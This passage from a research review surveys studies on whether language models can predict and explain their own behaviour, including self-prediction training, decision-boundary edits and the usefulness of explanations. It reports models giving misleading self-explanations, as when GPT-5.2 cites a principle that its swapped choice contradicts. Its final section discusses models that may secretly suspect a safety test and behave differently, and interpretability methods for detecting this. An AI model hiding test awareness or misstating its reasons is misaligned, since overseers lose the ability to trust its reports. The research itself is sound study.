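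Both models improved substantially on new conversations and came within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8's AUC. The training also helped on a different kind of question. The researchers gave the models online posts about personal disputes, along with the user's opinion on who was to blame, and asked whether the verdict would change without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered yes. Afterwards, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed the verdict and 9% of those where it had not, compared with 67% and 12% for Opus. The larger model still answered yes in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had changed the verdict.

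Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits, but their confident, specific claims were often wrong and misled strong models.

A model that predicts its own behaviour well may have *privileged access*, meaning information about itself that an outside observer lacks, or it may just have learned from examples how such models behave. To distinguish these explanations, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same claims about Qwen, then trained both on the same claims about Llama. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did.

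Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, reached the opposite conclusion with the same two model families. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A". They trained Qwen and Llama to predict whether Qwen's answer would change without the hint, and what the new answer would be. After training, Qwen got both parts right for 83.4% of questions and Llama for 58.1%. Without training, Qwen got both right for 8.9%.

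Qwen can predict its answer without the hint by answering the question again and ignoring the hint, while Llama has to guess what Qwen would say. This may explain part of Qwen's advantage, and it does not require Qwen to observe its own reasoning. Answering again would help less with CHIVE's claims, where the model would have to imagine answering a long, edited prompt many times. Karvonen and colleagues suggest another reason for the disagreement. Their prompts are so varied that both models may still have been learning the basic patterns of the target's behaviour, which would hide any advantage from self-knowledge.

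Li and colleagues also trained models to describe what activates features inside Llama-3.1-8B. Llama scored 76 out of 100 and Qwen scored 70, but two models closely related to Llama scored 77. On this task, the advantage seems to come from having similar activations rather than from being the same model.

### Can a model explain itself without special training?

Two studies led by the same researcher seem to conflict on models without such training. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to propose edits that would reverse their own decisions. In one task, the models used a person's age and education to judge whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each model judged all 1,920 combinations of age and education, so the researchers knew exactly where its answers changed.

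When the researchers asked the models for any edit that would reverse the decision, 97% of the proposed edits worked, but many were too large to be useful. In a similar task about house prices, OpenAI's o3 often proposed the biggest possible house, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. When the researchers asked for the smallest edit that would work, only 36% of the edits in the income task reversed the decision. The models had mostly changed too little. Across all the tasks, the models found the smallest working edit about 15% of the time.

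Inconsistent answers did not cause the failures, since 91% of one model's failed edits still failed under 50 rewordings of the question. Trouble measuring the size of an edit did not cause them either, since the reasoning models measured it almost perfectly. None of 30 reasoning samples from one of these models addressed how the model itself would answer after the edit. When the researchers told it to address this, its success rate rose only from 21% to 23%.

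Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether an explanation helps someone else predict the model's answers. Each of 18 models made a decision, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained it. Other models then predicted its decision about a slightly different patient, with and without seeing the explanation. The researchers measured the benefit as

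gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30% of the possible improvement. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations were useful on average.

These results are compatible because a model may correctly report that a patient's age affected its decision without being able to report the age at which the decision would change. The models in the second study were also newer.

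Most of the benefit came from having a sensible explanation of the decision, whichever model wrote it, rather than from self-knowledge. Replacing each explanation with one by a different model that had made the same decision reduced the gain from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and by between 1.7 and 3 percentage points for the other families.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were seriously wrong, leading all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, it chose to swerve. The stated principle would have given the same choice both times, so the edit exposed a problem that nobody could have found by reading the explanation. But the model answered each version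 only once, so repeated runs would be needed to rule out chance.

Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test on unusual behaviour in ordinary conversations, and the untrained models' explanations gave no benefit. The cases an error analyst sees are more like these conversations than like decisions based on a short list of facts about a patient.

Written reasoning can mislead in the same way. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 replies, and its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 replies.

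Asking a model for an explanation can also make its answers less accurate, according to evidence cited in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026). The paper adds that explanations can differ from one run to the next. An analyst who wants a mistake explained should therefore record the answer first, then ask for an explanation more than once, and test the explanations by editing the prompt.

### Suspicion that a model does not mention

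Some suspected causes are very hard to test by editing the prompt. Suppose a model with access to a company's files declines to leak them during a safety test. It may have declined because leaking is wrong, or because it suspected a test without saying so.

A researcher could try to remove the model's suspicion that it is being tested by replacing an unlikely company name or adding more realistic emails. But these edits also change the situation the model is responding to, so if it then leaks the files, the new details may be the reason. If it still declines, another sign of a test may be the reason. Telling the model that the situation is real could make it more suspicious.

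Developers turn to interpretability tools for this kind of question. Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic's safety reports on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 used them to look for signs that the models suspected they were being tested without saying so, mostly with warnings about how far to trust the results. Because nobody can check the tools' answers in these cases, Karvonen and colleagues argue for testing the tools on behaviour whose causes are known from editing the prompt. They regard poor results on those tests as a bad sign for the harder cases.

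Unspoken suspicion may be easier to detect than the effect of `max` and `min`, because the idea of a test would stand out in the activations if nothing in the prompt mentioned one. But detecting it would show only that the model encodes the suspicion, not that the suspicion changed its behaviour. To test whether it did, researchers could suppress the activations linked to suspicion and see whether the model starts to leak files, then suppress equally strong but unrelated activations as a control. The comparison of the three tools did not allow such interventions, so it does not show how well they would work.
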